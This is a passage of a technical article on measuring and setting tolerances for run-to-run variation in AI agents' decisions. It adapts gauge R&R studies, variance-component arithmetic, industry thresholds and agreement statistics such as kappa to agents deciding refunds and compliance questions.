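# Measuring and setting tolerances for run-to-run variation in AI agent decisions

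## What it means for an agent's decision to repeat

Run-to-run variation is the difference between an AI system's decisions when it handles the same case more than once. Suzuki (2026) recorded an example in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Suzuki gave a language model public regulatory documents about a blood glucose meter and asked whether they met the requirement that the study in question include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. One run returned "Satisfied", and another run on the same day, from a character-for-character identical request, returned "Not satisfied".

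In the "Satisfied" run, the agent justified its answer by quoting precision studies that used ten meters. In the "Not satisfied" run, it quoted another part of the same document, where the manufacturer had tested five meters with two replicates each, and gave the low count as its reason. An expert who saw only one of these answers would have had no sign that the other was possible. Suzuki takes no position on which label is right, because the study concerns only whether answers repeat.

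Manufacturers have long had the same problem with gauges and inspectors giving different results for the same part. They measure this variation with gauge repeatability and reproducibility (R&R) studies, in which several people measure the same parts several times, and they set limits on how much they will accept. Applying these methods to AI requires care with terminology, since engineers and AI researchers often use the same term for different things.

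### Agents, runs and temperature

An AI agent is a language model inside a larger program that lets it act. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, lists the features that set agents apart: they interpret a goal and break it into tasks, call outside tools and data, keep state between steps, and revise their plans with some autonomy. A refund agent might read a complaint, look up the order, check the policy and issue the payment.

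A case is one input that calls for a decision, such as that complaint. A run is one complete attempt by the agent to decide one case, however many steps it takes. Each of Suzuki's two runs was the simplest kind, with one request, one response and no tools.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software draws one. Raising the sampling temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn, lowering it favours the most likely ones, and at zero the software takes the most likely token.

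Han's experiments partly support the idea that variation comes from random sampling and disappears at temperature zero. Han ran a small open model on a local machine, five times on each of 32 constructed financial cases, and computed the average share of runs that gave a case's most common decision. The share was 1.000 at temperature zero. With temperature unset and the random seed varying, it fell to 0.912, and to 0.794 when ten agents passed reports along a chain to a final decider.

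Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same decision every time, though. Computers round when they add decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's servers group requests from many customers in ways that change this order. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the small difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token. Han saw one deviating decision in 320 runs of a commercially hosted model at temperature zero, and offers it as a counterexample, not as an estimate of the rate. Han and Suzuki both found that some hosted models now reject or ignore the temperature setting.

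### Repeatability, reproducibility, bias and correctness

The science of measurement has established terms for all this. They come from *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), and the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (third edition, JCGM, 2012).

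Precision is how closely independent results agree under stated conditions. ISO adds that it "does not relate to the true value". Repeatability is precision when the method, item, operator, equipment and place stay the same and the results are obtained within a short interval. Reproducibility is precision when the laboratory, operator and equipment all change. ISO treats repeatability as the extreme with the least variation and reproducibility as the extreme with the most, and allows for intermediate conditions, such as one laboratory working over a longer period. JCGM therefore asks anyone who specifies reproducibility conditions to list, as far as practical, what changed and what did not.

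These definitions need only small changes to apply to agents. A condition is anything that an evaluator holds fixed within a set of runs and varies between sets, such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, the model, the serving route, or the day. Repeatability is how closely decisions on the same case agree when every controllable condition stays the same. The definition is limited to controllable conditions because the customer of a hosted model can fix the request but not the hardware and software behind it. Reproducibility is how closely the decisions agree when a condition that should not matter changes. By these definitions, Suzuki's pair is a failure of repeatability.

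AI papers do not always follow this usage. Suzuki and Han both write "reproducibility" where a metrologist would write "repeatability". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" for repeatability and puts changes of wording under "robustness".

Bias is the gap between the average of many results and the true value. ISO prefers the positive term "trueness", which means the closeness of that average to the true value. Accuracy is the closeness of a single result to the true value, and both bias and random scatter reduce it. For decisions, a plainer word is "correctness", meaning whether the decision matches the right one.

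Judging whether an agent's decision is right requires a reference decision to compare it with. When a true value is unavailable, ISO accepts a value from scientific theory, one assigned by a recognised body or a consensus from collaborative experiments. If none of these exists, it accepts the mean of a specified population of measurements. For a refund request, the reference could be a written policy, a supervisor's ruling or the agreement of a panel. Falling back on a mean is risky with agents, because an evaluator who uses the agent's own most common decision as the reference will find the agent mostly right even if that decision is wrong.

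### Consistent and wrong

An agent can be highly repeatable and still wrong, just as a ruler with its first two millimetres worn off gives the same wrong length every time. An agent's average success rate, the usual headline score, cannot show this kind of failure.

Rabanser and colleagues separate consistency from success rate with a formula. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and score the task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both succeed in 70% of runs. One always succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and always fails on the other three, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds 70% of the time on every task, so its consistency is 0.16. A business could route the first agent's three failing tasks to a person, but this wouldn't work for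 the second agent, which fails equally often on every task.

The formula compares only whether runs succeed, so it can miss differences between decisions. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund on Monday and wrongly pays double on Tuesday fails both times and therefore counts as perfectly consistent.

Agents can fail consistently in practice. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025), which studies agents that run software tests written in ordinary language, describes a model that either produced the expected outcome very often or failed just as consistently.

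Han's results show a worse problem, in which repeatability rose because the system stopped telling cases apart. As Han lengthened the chain from five agents to forty, the share of runs that gave the most common decision rose from 0.750 to 0.875. Eight of the cases were money-laundering alerts that had at first split between "clear" and "escalate", but with forty agents the system escalated all eight. Han also measured how widely decisions spread across cases, on a scale where 0 means that every case gets the same answer and 1 means an even spread. The spread fell from 0.324 with one agent to 0.086 with forty.

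The sample is small, and Han warns that the spread measure is unstable at this size. The measure also doesn't show which escalations were mistakes. Regardless of these results, an agent that gives every case the same default is perfectly repeatable but useless. A repeatability figure therefore needs to be accompanied by a second measure of whether the agent separates cases that really differ.

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) applies the theory of psychological testing to language models that classify segments of recordings. It argues that differences between segments are meaningful only after the tool has been shown to be repeatable, because otherwise they may be noise.

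### From the factory study to the agent study

*Making Sense of Gage R&R Analysis* (Harkins, 2025) starts from the equation Y = T + e, where the gauge's reading (Y) is the true value (T) plus an error (e). A gauge study splits up the error. In a common design, three operators each measure the same ten parts three times, for a total of 90 measurements.

When one operator gets different readings from the same part, engineers call this equipment variation, or repeatability. It comes from things like friction, dust or wear in the gauge. They call differences between operators appraiser variation, or reproducibility, which comes from how each operator handles the gauge. Harkins gives the example of a gauge with spring-loaded rods for measuring deep holes. Each operator has to position the gauge, lock it, withdraw it and then measure it with a second tool.

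| Factory study | Agent study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Case | One refund request |
| Appraiser (operator) | Condition | One wording of the instructions |
| Trial | Run | One complete attempt at the request |
| Gauge | Agent with its settings | Model, tools and stored instructions |
| Equipment variation | Repeatability | Runs differ under one wording |
| Appraiser variation | Reproducibility | Wordings lead to different decisions |

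The same design for an agent would use ten refund requests, three wordings and three runs of each combination, again 90 runs in all. The analysis divides the total variance into variance components, the shares that come from each source. It can also detect interactions, such as a factory operator who reads one particular part high. For an agent, an interaction could be a wording that changes the decision only on complaints with a missing receipt.

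The loosest match in the table is between appraisers and conditions. A factory has a definite set of operators, and the study can use the people who will do the job. An evaluator has to invent the wordings because there is no natural population to draw them from. Three paraphrases that stay close to the original will make an agent look more consistent than three that depart further from it.

### An instrument or a process

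The table treats the agent as a measuring instrument. On this view, each case has a fact to determine, such as whether a file meets a requirement, and the agent's job is to determine it, so the right test is a gauge study.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, treat language models that judge other models' work as measuring instruments. They cite gauge R&R as an industrial precedent and argue that evaluators should measure a judge's noise before fixing any pass mark. They conclude that, on a service many customers share, "a model name is not a frozen instrument". ISO's definitions assume a measurement process under control. A steel gauge stays the same from one trial to the next unless somebody damages it, but a provider can change the system behind a model's name without telling anyone.

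But a refund agent that pays out money does more than read off a fact. The process reading treats the payment as the agent's product and asks whether it stays within limits. This calls for a capability index, a ratio that compares the allowed range with the spread of the process's output. The user of the decision sets that range by declaring a tolerance in advance, which is the largest variation they will accept. Metrology has a near equivalent in JCGM's "target measurement uncertainty", an upper limit chosen to suit the intended use of the results.

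The right reading depends largely on what happens after the agent answers. Han distinguishes agents that assist, recommend, act with approval or act autonomously. A credit agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the decision to a person, while the same agent with authority to deny the loan makes it itself. The instrument reading suits an agent that assists or recommends, and the process reading suits one that acts. Many agents need both readings. For example, an agent that triages money-laundering alerts classifies each alert and then closes it.

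When an agent is viewed as a process, its faults are measured by the spread among runs on the same case, or by the distance from each case's right answer. A wide spread across cases is not a fault in itself, because an agent's cases call for different decisions, whereas a factory line makes the same part to one target.

The other complication is that something has to measure the product. A factory uses a gauge, and Harkins stresses that a capability study is only as good as its gauge data. For an agent, the gauge is the grader, meaning the person, program or model that labels or scores what the agent did. A grader can also vary from run to run, so studying the agent as a process requires studying the grader as a measuring instrument too.

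### Where the analogy strains

Measuring a steel part usually doesn't change it, but running an agent can change the case it is deciding. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents modify data and trigger side effects that nobody can reverse. If an agent pays a refund in the first run, it finds the refund already paid in the second and rightly refuses. The decisions differ because the first run changed the case, whereas ISO's definitions assume an identical item.

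Metrology also deals with measurements that change the thing being measured. In JCGM's example, a voltmeter lowers the voltage of the battery it is measuring, but the engineer can calculate the undisturbed value from the resistances. When an agent issues a refund, it changes the records that the next run starts from, and no calculation can correct for that. The evaluator has to restore the order records, files and mailboxes before each run, or give each run its own copy.

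ISO's definition of precision requires independent results, and an agent's results are not independent if it carries notes or conversation from one run to the next. With Monday's decision in its context, the agent may well repeat it on Tuesday, and the study would then overstate how consistent its decisions are for new customers. Starting every run with an empty memory restores independence, but if the deployed agent keeps a memory, this tests a somewhat different agent. In that case, it seems better to save one realistic memory, load it afresh for every run, and treat the choice of memory as a test condition.

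Steps within a run also depend on one another. This isn't a problem if the run is the unit of analysis, but it means the evaluator has to specify what must repeat. In Han's ten-agent chain with temperature unset, the recorded text differed between runs at every stage in all 32 cases, while the final decision differed in only 25. An auditor who needs to reconstruct the reasoning would count the other seven as failures too, because the recorded text differed even though the decision repeated.

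The biggest problem for the arithmetic is that many agent decisions are categories. JCGM states that measurement "does not apply to nominal properties", which are properties without magnitude, such as a country code or the colour of paint. ISO's accuracy standard covers only results on a continuous scale, and ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) describes the series that standard belongs to as mathematically unsuitable for yes-or-no and other categorical results.

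Suzuki's model could also return "Cannot determine". If we number the labels 1 for "Satisfied", 2 for "Cannot determine" and 3 for "Not satisfied", the average of the two contradictory runs is "Cannot determine", which neither run returned.

When decisions are categories, an evaluator can count disagreements between runs. The pair disagreement rate is the chance that two runs on the same case give different decisions. If an agent approves a request in 80% of runs and otherwise refuses it, the rate for that request is 32%. The unstable-case share is the share of cases on which at least one of K runs differs from the others, and it rises with K. The same request has a 32% chance of appearing unstable in two runs and an 89% chance in ten, so a report of this share means little without the number of runs.

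Metrologists are working to cover such decisions. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the draft fourth edition of the vocabulary expands the treatment of nominal properties, and the committee agreed in January 2026 to send the draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote. In November 2025, a workshop held by one of the committee's working groups also identified uncertainty in AI classification as a relevant topic.

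Some agent decisions are ordinary numbers, such as a refund amount, a credit limit or a risk score. For these, an evaluator can start with the same arithmetic that factories use.

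## The gauge study calculation for numerical decisions

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to set partial refunds, in dollars, for goods that arrive damaged. An evaluator tests it with the same 90-run design as before: ten complaints, three wordings of the instructions and three runs of each combination. The figures are fictional, but the arithmetic comes from *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010), the reference manual of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body of carmakers and their suppliers.

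### Splitting the variance

The model treats each refund as a sum of five terms:

refund = overall average + case + wording + case-by-wording + run

The case term is how far a complaint's typical refund lies above or below the overall average. The wording term is how much a wording raises or lowers refunds in general. The case-by-wording term, or interaction, is the extra effect a wording has on a particular complaint. The run term is the difference that remains when the agent handles the same complaint under the same wording again.

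Statisticians call the design "crossed" because it pairs every complaint with every wording. They call the model "random-effects" because it treats complaints, wordings and runs as random draws from larger populations. If the draws are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

The evaluator can measure the run variance directly by calculating the variance of the three refunds within each combination and averaging the results, which gives 9 here. To estimate the other components, the evaluator has to subtract the noise that remains after averaging the runs.

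- **Interaction.** The evaluator averages the three runs in each of the 30 combinations, then removes the general effects of case and wording. What is left has a variance of 15. An average of three runs keeps a third of the run variance, which is 3, so the interaction variance is 12.
- **Wording.** The average refunds under the three wordings are $57.65, $60.00 and $62.35, which have a variance of 5.5. Each average covers ten complaints and 30 runs, so it contains 12/10 + 9/30 = 1.5 of noise. The wording variance is 4.
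- **Case.** The ten complaints' averages have a variance of 405. Each covers three wordings and nine runs, so the noise is 12/3 + 9/9 = 5, and the case variance is 400.

All three wordings were used with the same ten complaints, so differences between complaints don't distort the comparison of wording averages, which is the main reason to cross the design.

Software reports the same calculation as mean squares. A mean square is one of these variances multiplied by the number of runs in each average, so the mean square for wording is 5.5 × 30 = 165. The degrees of freedom are the number of independent pieces of information used to calculate each mean square.

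| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 9 | 3,645 | run + 3 × interaction + 9 × case | (3,645 − 45) / 9 = 400 |
| Wording | 2 | 165 | run + 3 × interaction + 30 × wording | (165 − 45) / 30 = 4 |
| Case by wording | 18 | 45 | run + 3 × interaction | (45 − 9) / 3 = 12 |
| Run | 60 | 9 | run | 9 |

In a study of a different size, the 3 becomes the number of runs per combination, the 9 becomes the number of wordings times that number, and the 30 becomes the number of cases times that number.

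The measurement variance is the sum of every component except the case component, 4 + 12 + 9 = 25, so the standard deviation is $5. The interaction is the largest of these components. Changing the wording moves the average refund by only about $2, but it also shifts refunds for individual complaints by about $3.50 in either direction. An evaluator who compared only the three averages would miss these individual shifts.

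Anyone quoting a "reproducibility" figure from such a study has to say what it includes, because sources define the term differently. AIAG lists the wording (appraiser) effect and the interaction separately, which would give $2 for the wording alone. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), part of the documentation for a statistics package, adds the interaction to reproducibility, which gives $4. AIAG also notes that the standards body ASTM uses the word for the whole measurement variation, which gives $5.

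AIAG asks for the runs to be done in random order, so that any drift spreads evenly over the study. If an evaluator ran the first wording on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and the provider changed the model overnight, the calculation would include the effect of the model change in the effect of the wording.

### Four verdicts on the same agent

Is $5 too much? Factories have several ways of answering, and they give the refund agent very different marks.

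The most common figure is the percentage of study variation, which is the measurement standard deviation divided by the total standard deviation. The total variance is 425, so the total standard deviation is $20.62, and the percentage is 5 / 20.62 = 24.3%.

The number of distinct categories estimates how many groups of cases the instrument can reliably tell apart. It is 1.41 times the case standard deviation, divided by the measurement standard deviation, rounded down. Here 1.41 × 20 / 5 = 5.64, so the agent can distinguish five sizes of refund.

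The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the case variance divided by the total variance, which here is 400 / 425 = 0.94. It has a counterpart for yes-or-no outcomes.

Finally, the precision-to-tolerance ratio compares the measurement variation with the range the user will accept. Suppose the retailer has set a tolerance of $15 above or below the right refund, a range of $30. Six standard deviations of measurement variation also come to $30, so the ratio is 100%. Six standard deviations cover 99.73% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. AIAG notes that an older convention used 5.15, for 99% coverage. With that multiplier, the ratio would be 86%.

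AIAG considers a percentage below 10% generally acceptable, 10% to 30% acceptable for some applications, and above 30% unacceptable. It also recommends at least five distinct categories. The refund agent's percentage of study variation falls in the middle range, and its number of categories just meets the minimum, but its percentage of tolerance is well above 30%.

Three of the four figures (the percentage of study variation, the number of categories and the ICC) depend only on the ratio of case spread to measurement spread, which is 4 to 1 here. An agent that reaches five categories, for example, must have a study-variation percentage of about 27% or less. Passing all three therefore adds no assurance beyond passing one.

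That ratio also depends on which test cases the evaluator chooses. In the next table, the agent is the same and only the variety among the ten complaints changes.

| Standard deviation of cases | Percentage of study variation | Distinct categories | ICC | Precision-to-tolerance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 70.7% | 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| $20 | 24.3% | 5 | 0.94 | 100% |
| $50 | 9.95% | 14 | 0.99 | 100% |

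With similar complaints the agent looks useless, and with very mixed ones it looks excellent. Its refunds vary by the same $5 throughout.

A gauge can also rate better against the tolerance than against total variation. In a worked example in JMP's *Measurement Systems Analysis*, a gauge has a repeatability variance of 0.2213, the parts have a variance of 1, and the tolerance is 10 units wide. The gauge's variation is 28% of the tolerance, which is inside AIAG's middle band, but 43% of total variation, which AIAG would call unacceptable.

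### Why the tolerance has to stand apart from the test set

A customer who receives $15 too little loses $15 regardless of which other complaints are in the evaluator's sample. If the retailer set its limit as a percentage of study variation, it could make the agent pass by adding a few complaints about expensive furniture to the sample.

AIAG warns that a supplier may manipulate a study by producing parts outside the expected process variation, and it advises against using the variation across all the parts as the basis for comparison when they are very dissimilar. By contrast, Arthur (2017), in *Gage R&R (Repeatability and Reproducibility)*, tells practitioners that the biggest mistake people make is pulling ten parts straight off the production line, because such parts vary too little: "You need bad parts to do a good GR&R." This is sensible for testing a gauge over its whole range, but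 it also shows how much the percentage depends on the sample.

The study-variation figures are still useful for amounts of money, where the ICC or the number of categories can show whether the agent separates cases that really differ. This works only if the test cases resemble the agent's real workload. AIAG likewise prefers variation from the study's own parts only when those parts represent the process. Otherwise, it allows figures from a similar process, a target performance level or the tolerance.

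A precision-to-tolerance ratio of 100% would be unacceptable for a factory gauge, because variation between the parts takes up most of the allowed range and the gauge should use very little of it. The retailer's range is centred on the right amount for each complaint, so it only has to cover the agent's own errors. If those errors are normally distributed and centred on the right amount, about three refunds in a thousand fall outside the range, which makes 100% borderline on the process reading. On the instrument reading, where the agent's figure feeds into somebody else's decision, the factory's stricter limits make more sense. A 30% limit would then require an allowed range of $100, or plus or minus $50.

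German carmakers already start with the tolerance. According to *AIAG–VDA Convergence* (Lay, 2025), the German Association of the Automotive Industry's manual VDA 5 commonly limits the measuring system's uncertainty to 15% of the tolerance and the whole measuring process's uncertainty to 30%. Before production starts, planners also run the calculation backwards to find the smallest tolerance a measuring process could be used for. A retailer could do the same before deciding how much an agent may pay out unsupervised.

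### The thresholds and Wheeler's objection

The 10%, 30% and five-category guidelines appear in the fourth edition of AIAG's manual, which dates from June 2010 and is still current. AIAG and its German counterpart are merging their manuals one at a time. In July, AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026) announced the second joint manual, on statistical process control. The joint measurement manual was still at the project-application stage in a June status list from VDA QMC (2026), the German association's quality centre, and the group is due to finish it in late 2027.

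AIAG says that using the guidelines alone as pass marks "is NOT an acceptable practice". It points out that the figures are estimates and that the right limit depends on the use. For example, 30% may be fine for a room thermostat, but a laboratory needs a lower figure. Factories have largely ignored this advice. According to Lay, companies worldwide have written the under-10% target into their operating procedures.

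AIAG's own example, which analyses one set of 90 readings in two ways, supports the caution. An older method based on ranges gives 26.7% and five categories, while the mean squares give 27.9% and four categories. Even so, the sample report attached to the second analysis rates the system acceptable. Arthur, working from AIAG's data, obtains either 27.9% or 30.1% from the mean squares depending on the treatment of the interaction, so that choice can determine whether the result is above or below 30%.

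The statistician Donald Wheeler makes a more basic criticism. In *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies*, Wheeler (2011) traces the procedure to General Motors in the 1960s and argues that it has contained fundamental errors ever since. The best known is that the percentages don't add up to 100%. In the refund study, they are 97.0% of study variation for the complaints and 24.3% for the agent, a total of 121.3%. Each percentage is a ratio of standard deviations, which don't add the way variances do, so it is not a share of the total. Byron and statman, in *% Gauge R&R or Precision-to-Tolerance ratio*, a thread on JMP's user forum, repeat Wheeler's point that these proportions "aren't really proportions". *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies* makes the same criticism and finds that percentages based on variances do add up to 100%. In the refund study, those percentages are 94.1% for the complaints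 and 5.9% for the agent.

Wheeler recalls that when he presented the criticism to AIAG's group in 1992, they gave him an award and changed very little. In *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (2021), he repeats that the problems remain uncorrected.

AIAG's defence is partly that its manual carries a notice in capital letters that the percentages will not sum to 100%, and prints the variance shares in a separate column. AIAG prefers standard deviations because they have the same unit as the readings, and $5 is easier to picture than 25 squared dollars. In a 2012 comment under Wheeler's article, a reader signing as GaryAC argued that the method's inventors worked by hand, with arithmetic errors larger than any gain from a better formula, and that Wheeler's correction merely squares the result. GaryAC also objected that Wheeler offers no way to judge a gauge against a specification.

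Wheeler is right about the addition, and reading 24.3% as "a quarter of the variation" overstates the agent's share fourfold. GaryAC is also right that squaring alone doesn't change any verdict. Statistics By Jim's *What is Gage R&R?* gives limits of 1% and 9% for shares of variance. These are the squares of 10% and 30%, so the refund agent's 5.9% falls in the same middle band as before.

The larger disagreement is over how much measurement variation is acceptable. Wheeler sorts measuring systems into four classes of monitor, and SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* recommends his scheme in place of AIAG's limits. In an example from the documentation for SAS, another statistics package, measurement accounts for 6.7% of the variance and the ICC is 0.93, which Wheeler's scheme rates "First Class". The same system scores 26% on AIAG's scale, close to the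 unacceptable band.

For agents, though, GaryAC's point about specifications matters more than the dispute over percentages. Wheeler prefers the ICC, which adds up properly but is just as unsuitable for use as a tolerance. In the table above, it dropped from 0.94 to 0.50 when only the complaints changed.

Wheeler also raises a problem that changing the formula would not fix. Ten parts give at most nine degrees of freedom, so the estimate of part variation is "soft", as is every ratio that uses it. In the refund study, a rough 90% interval for the case standard deviation runs from about $14.50 to $33. Even if the $5 were exact, the percentage of study variation could be anywhere from 15% to 33%.

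### Which conditions count as random

The model treats the three wordings as a random sample from a population of wordings. AIAG makes this assumption about appraisers, and JMP tells users to select operators at random. Michael Petrovich, who had looked at thousands of industrial measuring systems, argued in a comment on Wheeler's 2011 article that operators are often a fixed factor. A factory with three inspectors wants to know how much those three differ from each other and has little interest in a hypothetical population of inspectors.

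Whether to treat a factor as fixed or as a sample depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the retailer is choosing between the three wordings, they are fixed, and the useful result is their averages: $57.65, $60.00 and $62.35. If staff will keep rewriting the instructions, or customers' phrasing will vary, the three wordings are a sample of many possible ones, and the useful figure is the variance of 4. When an evaluator is choosing between two particular models, the models are nearly always fixed.

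*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the crossed model to language models and treats prompt variants as random only if they all measure the same thing. The variants must share the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. An instruction to "be generous" would violate this condition because it changes the policy as well as its wording. The paper treats temperature, model and scoring method as fixed, and recommends reporting their effects in a sensitivity analysis alongside the main result unless the evaluator averages across them.

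Averaging several runs reduces only the variance from sources that differ between those runs. Suppose the retailer runs the agent three times on each complaint and pays the mean. If all three runs use the same wording, the run variance falls from 9 to 3 but the other 16 remains, so the standard deviation is $4.36. If each run uses a different wording, the total variance falls from 25 to 8.3, and the standard deviation is $2.89.

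Using a single wording hides the interaction between wording and complaint but doesn't remove it. Once the retailer has settled on one, repeated runs on a complaint vary by only $3, and a precision-to-tolerance ratio based on repeatability alone, as in JMP's example, drops to 60%. The interaction becomes a constant error on each complaint, so some customers always get a few dollars too little because of how the instructions are phrased, and rerunning under that wording won't reveal it.

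### What three wordings can and cannot show

Even with ninety runs, the wording variance is estimated from only three averages, so it has two degrees of freedom. In AIAG's example, the appraiser standard deviation is 0.227, with a 90% interval from 0.129 to 1.001. The upper limit is more than four times the estimate. Repeatability has far more degrees of freedom, and its interval is narrower, from 0.177 to 0.231.

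The refund study has the same problem. The same kind of rough calculation gives a range of about $0.60 to $10 for the wording standard deviation, which was estimated at $2. With the other components held at their estimates, the precision-to-tolerance ratio could be anywhere from 92% to 225%.

An evaluator can narrow the interval by adding wordings, but more runs per wording would barely help. Ten wordings with one run per combination would take 100 runs, only ten more than before, and would narrow the interval to roughly $1.10 to $3.80 if the components stayed the same. However, with only one run per combination, the evaluator cannot separate the interaction from run-to-run variation. For this reason, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which used a crossed design to compare providers' models scoring the same texts, splits its variance into only three parts: texts, providers and a remainder.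 An evaluator can recover the run variance by repeating some of the combinations.

Small studies can also produce negative variance estimates, even though a true variance can't be negative. The interaction variance is calculated by subtracting the run mean square from the interaction mean square, which can be the smaller of the two by chance. In AIAG's example, the mean squares were 0.020 for the interaction and 0.046 for the gauge, giving a variance of about −0.009. AIAG sets negative estimates to zero. When the interaction is not statistically significant, it also pools the interaction with the gauge error and recalculates, which here lowered the repeatability variance from 0.046 to 0.040.

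A zero obtained this way means only that the study found no sign of an effect. If the refund study's wording mean square had been 40 instead of 165, the estimate would have been slightly negative and the report would have shown zero. With only two degrees of freedom, that could easily happen even if the agent does respond to wording.

### Cases that the agent can handle only once

AIAG's standard procedure requires parts that do not change during the study. An agent that negotiates refunds with live customers can't meet this requirement, since a customer won't have the same conversation nine times. Factories have the same problem with destructive tests, and they commonly take several parts from one batch and treat them as the same part. Likewise, an evaluator could write near-copies of a complaint, with the same product, damage and price but a different name and order number. Any difference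 in how the agent treats the copies then counts as run variation, so the study will overstate that variation if the copies differ in a way that affects the agent's decision.

In a live trial, each customer's complaint is usually handled under only one wording. The cases are then "nested" within wordings, and the design loses most of its power to detect a wording effect. With ten different complaints under each wording, chance differences between the complaints would make the wording averages vary with a standard deviation of about $6.40, compared with $1.22 in the crossed study. The effect to detect is only $2. The nested study would need about 280 complaints per wording to match the crossed study's precision. It also cannot estimate the interaction between complaint and wording, because no complaint is handled under more than one wording.

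Nesting is more useful for studying variation over time. In JMP's example, an operator measures one part three times in quick succession, does so again later that day, and repeats both sessions on four more days. Measurements are nested in sessions and sessions in days, so the analysis can separate variation within a session from drift between sessions and days. For an agent on a hosted model, this design could show how much a refund depends on the day the complaint arrived.

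### When some cases vary more than others

The calculation assumes that every case has the same run variance. The refund study's run variance of 9 is an average over ten complaints, and it would be the same if nine of them had a variance of 1 and the tenth had 81. With the wording and interaction variances unchanged, about 13% of refunds on the tenth complaint would then fall outside the $15 limit, compared with roughly 0.03% on the others. Over all ten complaints, 1.3% would fall outside it, nearly five times the share predicted from the average.

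AIAG offers a version of the analysis that computes repeatability part by part. In its example data, the ten standard deviations range from 0.13 to 0.32, but chance could produce that spread with so few readings per part. The differences between appraisers are harder to attribute to chance. One varied far less from trial to trial than expected and another far more, and two wordings could differ in the same way. Agents also show some sign of uneven run variance. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three runs of the model Qwen3-32B reached the same yes-or-no conclusions on 45% of data samples that contained no real effect, but on only 15% of those with a weak effect. However, there were only 20 samples of each kind, and the three stronger models showed a smaller gap or none.

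Sometimes the spread grows with the refund amount. *Measurement Errors* (2024), on Michel Baudin's blog, contrasts a caliper, whose errors do not depend on the length, with instruments whose errors vary with the value they measure. An agent that is typically off by 5% is off by $1 on a $20 refund and $50 on a $1,000 one. The evaluator can analyse the logarithms of the refunds, which turns proportional errors into roughly constant ones, and the retailer should then state its tolerance as a percentage.

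The blog also disputes the habit of assuming that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. It argues that this is reasonable when an error is the sum of many small independent influences, but much less so when one influence dominates. One influence often dominates an agent's errors, because a single early reading of the policy can decide the whole amount. For example, an agent that pays $60 on a complaint in 99 runs out of 100 and $90 in the other has a run standard deviation of about $3, the same as in the refund study. If its refunds followed a normal distribution with that spread, fewer than one in a million would be more than $15 from the average, but one in a hundred is. Nine runs would most likely all pay $60 and so show no variation.

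An agent like this is choosing between two outcomes that happen to have prices, so the evaluator will learn more from counting how often the choice changes than from calculating a standard deviation in dollars.

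## Agreement statistics for yes-or-no decisions

An agent's repeatability on a yes-or-no request depends only on the probability *p* that a run ends in approval. Most published agreement statistics start from this probability and rescale the result. The same agent can score very differently on different statistics, mainly because they differ in how they account for whether an agent refuses almost every request or approves half of them.

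### From one case to many

If we score each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0, the runs on a case have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a run approves. Two independent runs disagree if the first approves and the second refuses, or the other way round, and each of these outcomes has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The pair disagreement rate is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice the run variance. It is zero when the agent always decides the same way and reaches its maximum of 50% when *p* is one half.

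With more than two labels, the rate at which two runs disagree is 1 minus the sum of the squared label probabilities. An agent that answers "Satisfied" in 60% of runs, "Cannot determine" in 30% and "Not satisfied" in 10% gives different answers in 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 54% of pairs of runs.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate *p*, and putting the observed share into the formula gives a disagreement rate that is too low on average. If four out of five runs approve, the formula gives 32%, but four of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree, which is 40%. Counting pairs gives the right rate on average with two or more runs, so two runs per case are enough to estimate the average rate over a large set of cases.

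Call that average *D*, and let π be the share of all decisions that are approvals. The total variance of the decisions is π(1 − π). Half of *D* is variance between runs, and the rest of the total is variance between cases. Dividing the case variance by the total gives the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = 1 − *D* / 2π(1 − π)

The denominator, 2π(1 − π), is the disagreement rate of an agent that approves the same share of requests but ignores their content. An ICC of 0 means the real agent repeats its decisions no more often than that agent would.

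### Correcting for chance

Two coin tosses agree half the time, so some agreement between runs means nothing. Statisticians usually correct for this with a ratio:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and calculates chance agreement from each rater's approval rate. If the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, chance agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Scott's pi replaces both rates with their average, as the formulas in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* show. Fleiss' kappa extends this pooled calculation to any number of raters.

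The choice between Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa depends on how the raters are selected. According to *What is kappa?* in the documentation for the Minitab statistics package, Cohen's kappa assumes specific, fixed raters, while Fleiss' kappa assumes raters drawn at random from a larger group. Repeated runs fit Fleiss' assumption better because the labels "first" and "second" are arbitrary. Swapping those labels on a few cases could change Cohen's kappa even though every decision stayed the same.

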